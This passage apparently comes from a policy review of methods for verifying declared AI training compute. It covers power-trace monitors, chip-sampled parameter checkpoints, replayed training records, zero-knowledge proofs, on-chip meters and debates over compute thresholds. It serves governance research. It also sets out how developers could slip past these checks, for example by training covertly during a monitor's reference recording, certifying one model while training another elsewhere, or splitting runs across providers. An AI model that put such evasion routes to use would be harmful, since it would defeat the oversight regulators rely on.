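*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that is trained to recognize declared work and flags everything else, so inspectors don't have to predict every disguise. In tests on one H200 running a small model, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for alarms that occur on many chips at once.

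Kimpson's monitor also depends on a reference recording that contains only the declared work. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and later fail to flag it. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording closely. They could also occasionally run a known training job to see whether the alarm goes off, although Kimpson found that a monitor could pass this test and still miss disguised training.

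Even a perfect classifier would show only that chips were training a model, not whether that model was the one the company had declared.

### Checking the history of a model

Shavit's 2023 plan was an early attempt to solve this. It would work in four steps:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip saves a copy of the model parameters in its memory, along with a short code calculated from them.
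2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and read the stored codes.
4. For each code, the developer produces the matching transcript. The two sides then retrain parts of the model on computers they both trust, to confirm that the transcript leads to the saved parameters.

A code with no matching transcript would be evidence of an undeclared training run. The plan could reveal such runs only if they took place on declared chips.

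Shavit estimated the number of inspections needed in a world with 10 million AI chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP within 30 days of its end, inspectors would need to examine roughly 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Smaller runs leave traces on fewer chips and are much harder to catch. Finding a run the size of GPT-3, at 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, among 10 million H100s would take about 2.4 million inspections a year.

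The retraining step was the least developed part. Repeating a whole run would take as much computing as the original, and the result would probably differ slightly each time. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) has since presented a working system that repeats only a small sample of the run. The system keeps a signed record of every update to the model, including fingerprints of the data and of the parameters before and after. It then replays about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, and compares the results with the record. If a developer faked 100 updates, a 1% sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and if the developer faked 500, the chance would be over 99%.

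Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In their main tests, it slowed training by at most 19% and used at most 11% more memory. This is much more practical than anything available in 2023, but the largest model was a hundredth of the size of the one in the balance sheet. They designed the system to make research results more trustworthy, and its practical version relies on a scrambled program that it assumes the developer cannot alter, though a government laboratory might be able to. A developer could also get an accurate certificate for one model while training another on different chips.

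Other projects vary who does the checking. In *OVIG* (2026), a customer hires a company to train a model, and a committee replays random parts of the work. The company gets paid only if every replayed part passes. In *AIBoMGen* (2026), developers submit their data and settings to a platform that does the training and signs a record of it. The prototype handles only tables and images.

Secure chips could sign workload certificates themselves. Ansari rated this idea low partly because Nvidia's protected mode did not yet cover jobs that run on several chips, as all large training runs do. Nvidia planned to extend the mode to such jobs.

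Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust a chip or a platform, because they can show that a calculation was correct without revealing the data behind it. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), developers can prove every update in a training run and combine the proofs into one certificate. But the proofs are slow to generate. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a 200-billion-parameter model would need up to five and a half hours per update, and large training runs have thousands or even millions of updates.

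Another kind of proof takes less computation but shows only that a finished model reaches a claimed score on examples that an auditor chose. The amount needed doesn't depend on the length of the training run, but the proof cannot show how much computation the training took.

### Meters, sensors and people

On-chip metering would count operations directly. The H100 already has counters that do this, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and operators can access them through the chip's firmware. Ansari describes two stronger designs, neither of which had a working prototype. One would spread up to 10,000 tiny security circuits across the chip, taking up less than 1% of an H100. The other would put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything going in and out of the AI chip.

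A meter would replace the doubtful utilisation figure in the balance sheet with a measurement. It would still give a total for each chip, not each model, so someone would have to add up the readings from thousands of chips and assign them to particular training runs. That assignment would again start from the developer's declaration.

Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of evidence so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. The layers are security features in the chips, devices that intercept data travelling between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The researchers think any one layer could verify compliance if states built it fully, but they expect that cheats could get around the three technical layers until research has advanced considerably.

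The three human layers could start much sooner. They are also the most useful against hidden data centres, because an insider may know about a building that no inspector has visited. But their reliability is hard to estimate, since it depends on how many people know about a hidden site and how loyal they are. A small military project with carefully chosen staff would be difficult to detect this way.

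### Why computation is harder to certify than chips

The computation behind a model can be done in many places on chips with several owners, and some of it may have gone into a different model, whereas a chip is in one place and usually has one owner.

Only the developer knows which model it trained on rented chips, so a certificate of training compute would need declarations from both the developer and the cloud company.

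The records become less informative if the developer rents from several providers. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, a language model that took about 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train. In principle, the same computation could appear in providers' records as 58 separate jobs of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Each provider would see only its own share, so regulators would need to add up the records across providers. A multilateral scheme could help because the providers may be in different countries, but they would have to share commercially sensitive information about their customers.

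Developers can also train one model on chips at distant sites. Ordinary training needs very fast connections because the chips constantly exchange results. Newer methods, such as the DiLoCo family of algorithms, let each site work alone for a while and then exchange compressed updates over the internet. The largest published run of this kind that Rahman found, as of May 2026, was Covenant-72B, which has 72.7 billion parameters and took 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, about 5% of the EU threshold. 0G Labs (2026), a company that develops such methods, says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025. That model would be larger, but training it did not necessarily take more computation, which also depends on the number of tokens.

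Rahman expects much larger distributed runs to be feasible and recommends tracking chips, rewarding whistleblowers, and limiting the memory as well as the speed of unregistered clusters. He expects internet speed limits and traffic monitoring to be ineffective. Distributed training wastes some computation, so it needs more chips for the same result, which makes a complete chip registry more valuable. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that governments could also require smaller clusters to register, but notes that this would make tracking harder and more intrusive.

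Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, creates a different problem, because every declaration can be accurate. Suppose the 200-billion-parameter model from the balance sheet writes 5 trillion tokens of training text for a 20-billion-parameter model. Training the small model takes 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and writing the text takes another 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which together are about a quarter of the EU threshold. Including the large model's training brings the total to 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, about twice the threshold. A certificate for the small model could truthfully give any of these figures, depending on which compute the rules count.

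If the large model came from another company or country, the developer might not know how much computation its training took. A scheme could require each certificate to name the models that supplied training data, but nobody has shown how to check that a developer has named them all.

### Do compute thresholds still mean anything?

Proposals for international agreements differ on how much training compute to allow. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them and finds that only four set a threshold above which states would ban training. These thresholds range from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

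Sceptics think any fixed number will soon be wrong. Hooker, whom Ansari quotes, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Rahman cites an estimate that better algorithms triple the efficiency of the main training stage each year. At that rate, a model that took 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train would take about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> two years later. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer before it answers, which adds nothing to its training total. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from the better ones, makes it harder to distinguish training from use.

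The EU's law allows regulators to change the threshold, though it sets no formula for doing so, and some researchers have recommended raising it to 10<sup>26</sup>. Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. Ansari reports that the computation used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, or grown sixteenfold in two years. A threshold meant to single out frontier models would have to rise at that rate, while one meant to catch a fixed level of ability would have to fall ninefold over the same two years. A single threshold cannot do both, so a treaty would have to state which purpose its threshold serves.

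Defenders of thresholds also argue that the largest training runs matter most because they produce new abilities. Shavit makes this case and accepts that his plan would miss small models, including some dangerous ones. The argument is a reasonable defence of thresholds as an early warning, but it is weaker for a ban, because much smaller developers may be able to match a frontier ability a few years after it first appears.

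Mueller goes further than most sceptics and, according to Ansari, regards AI as ordinary distributed computing, which governments could control only by controlling computing in general. Published evidence does not yet support this for frontier models, since Covenant-72B is far below the thresholds in force. Ansari nevertheless thinks large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade if distributed methods keep improving.

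Baker and colleagues separate the choice of rule from the problem of checking compliance with it. States could verify that a model took less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train and still be wrong to think it safe. Baker and colleagues also point out that much of the checking is the same whatever the rule, because inspectors first have to establish which models, data and code a developer used. Training records are therefore more likely than meters to stay useful if governments replace compute limits with tests of what models can do. Governments would then have less use for meters, but they would still need to know that the model they were testing was the one the developer had trained.
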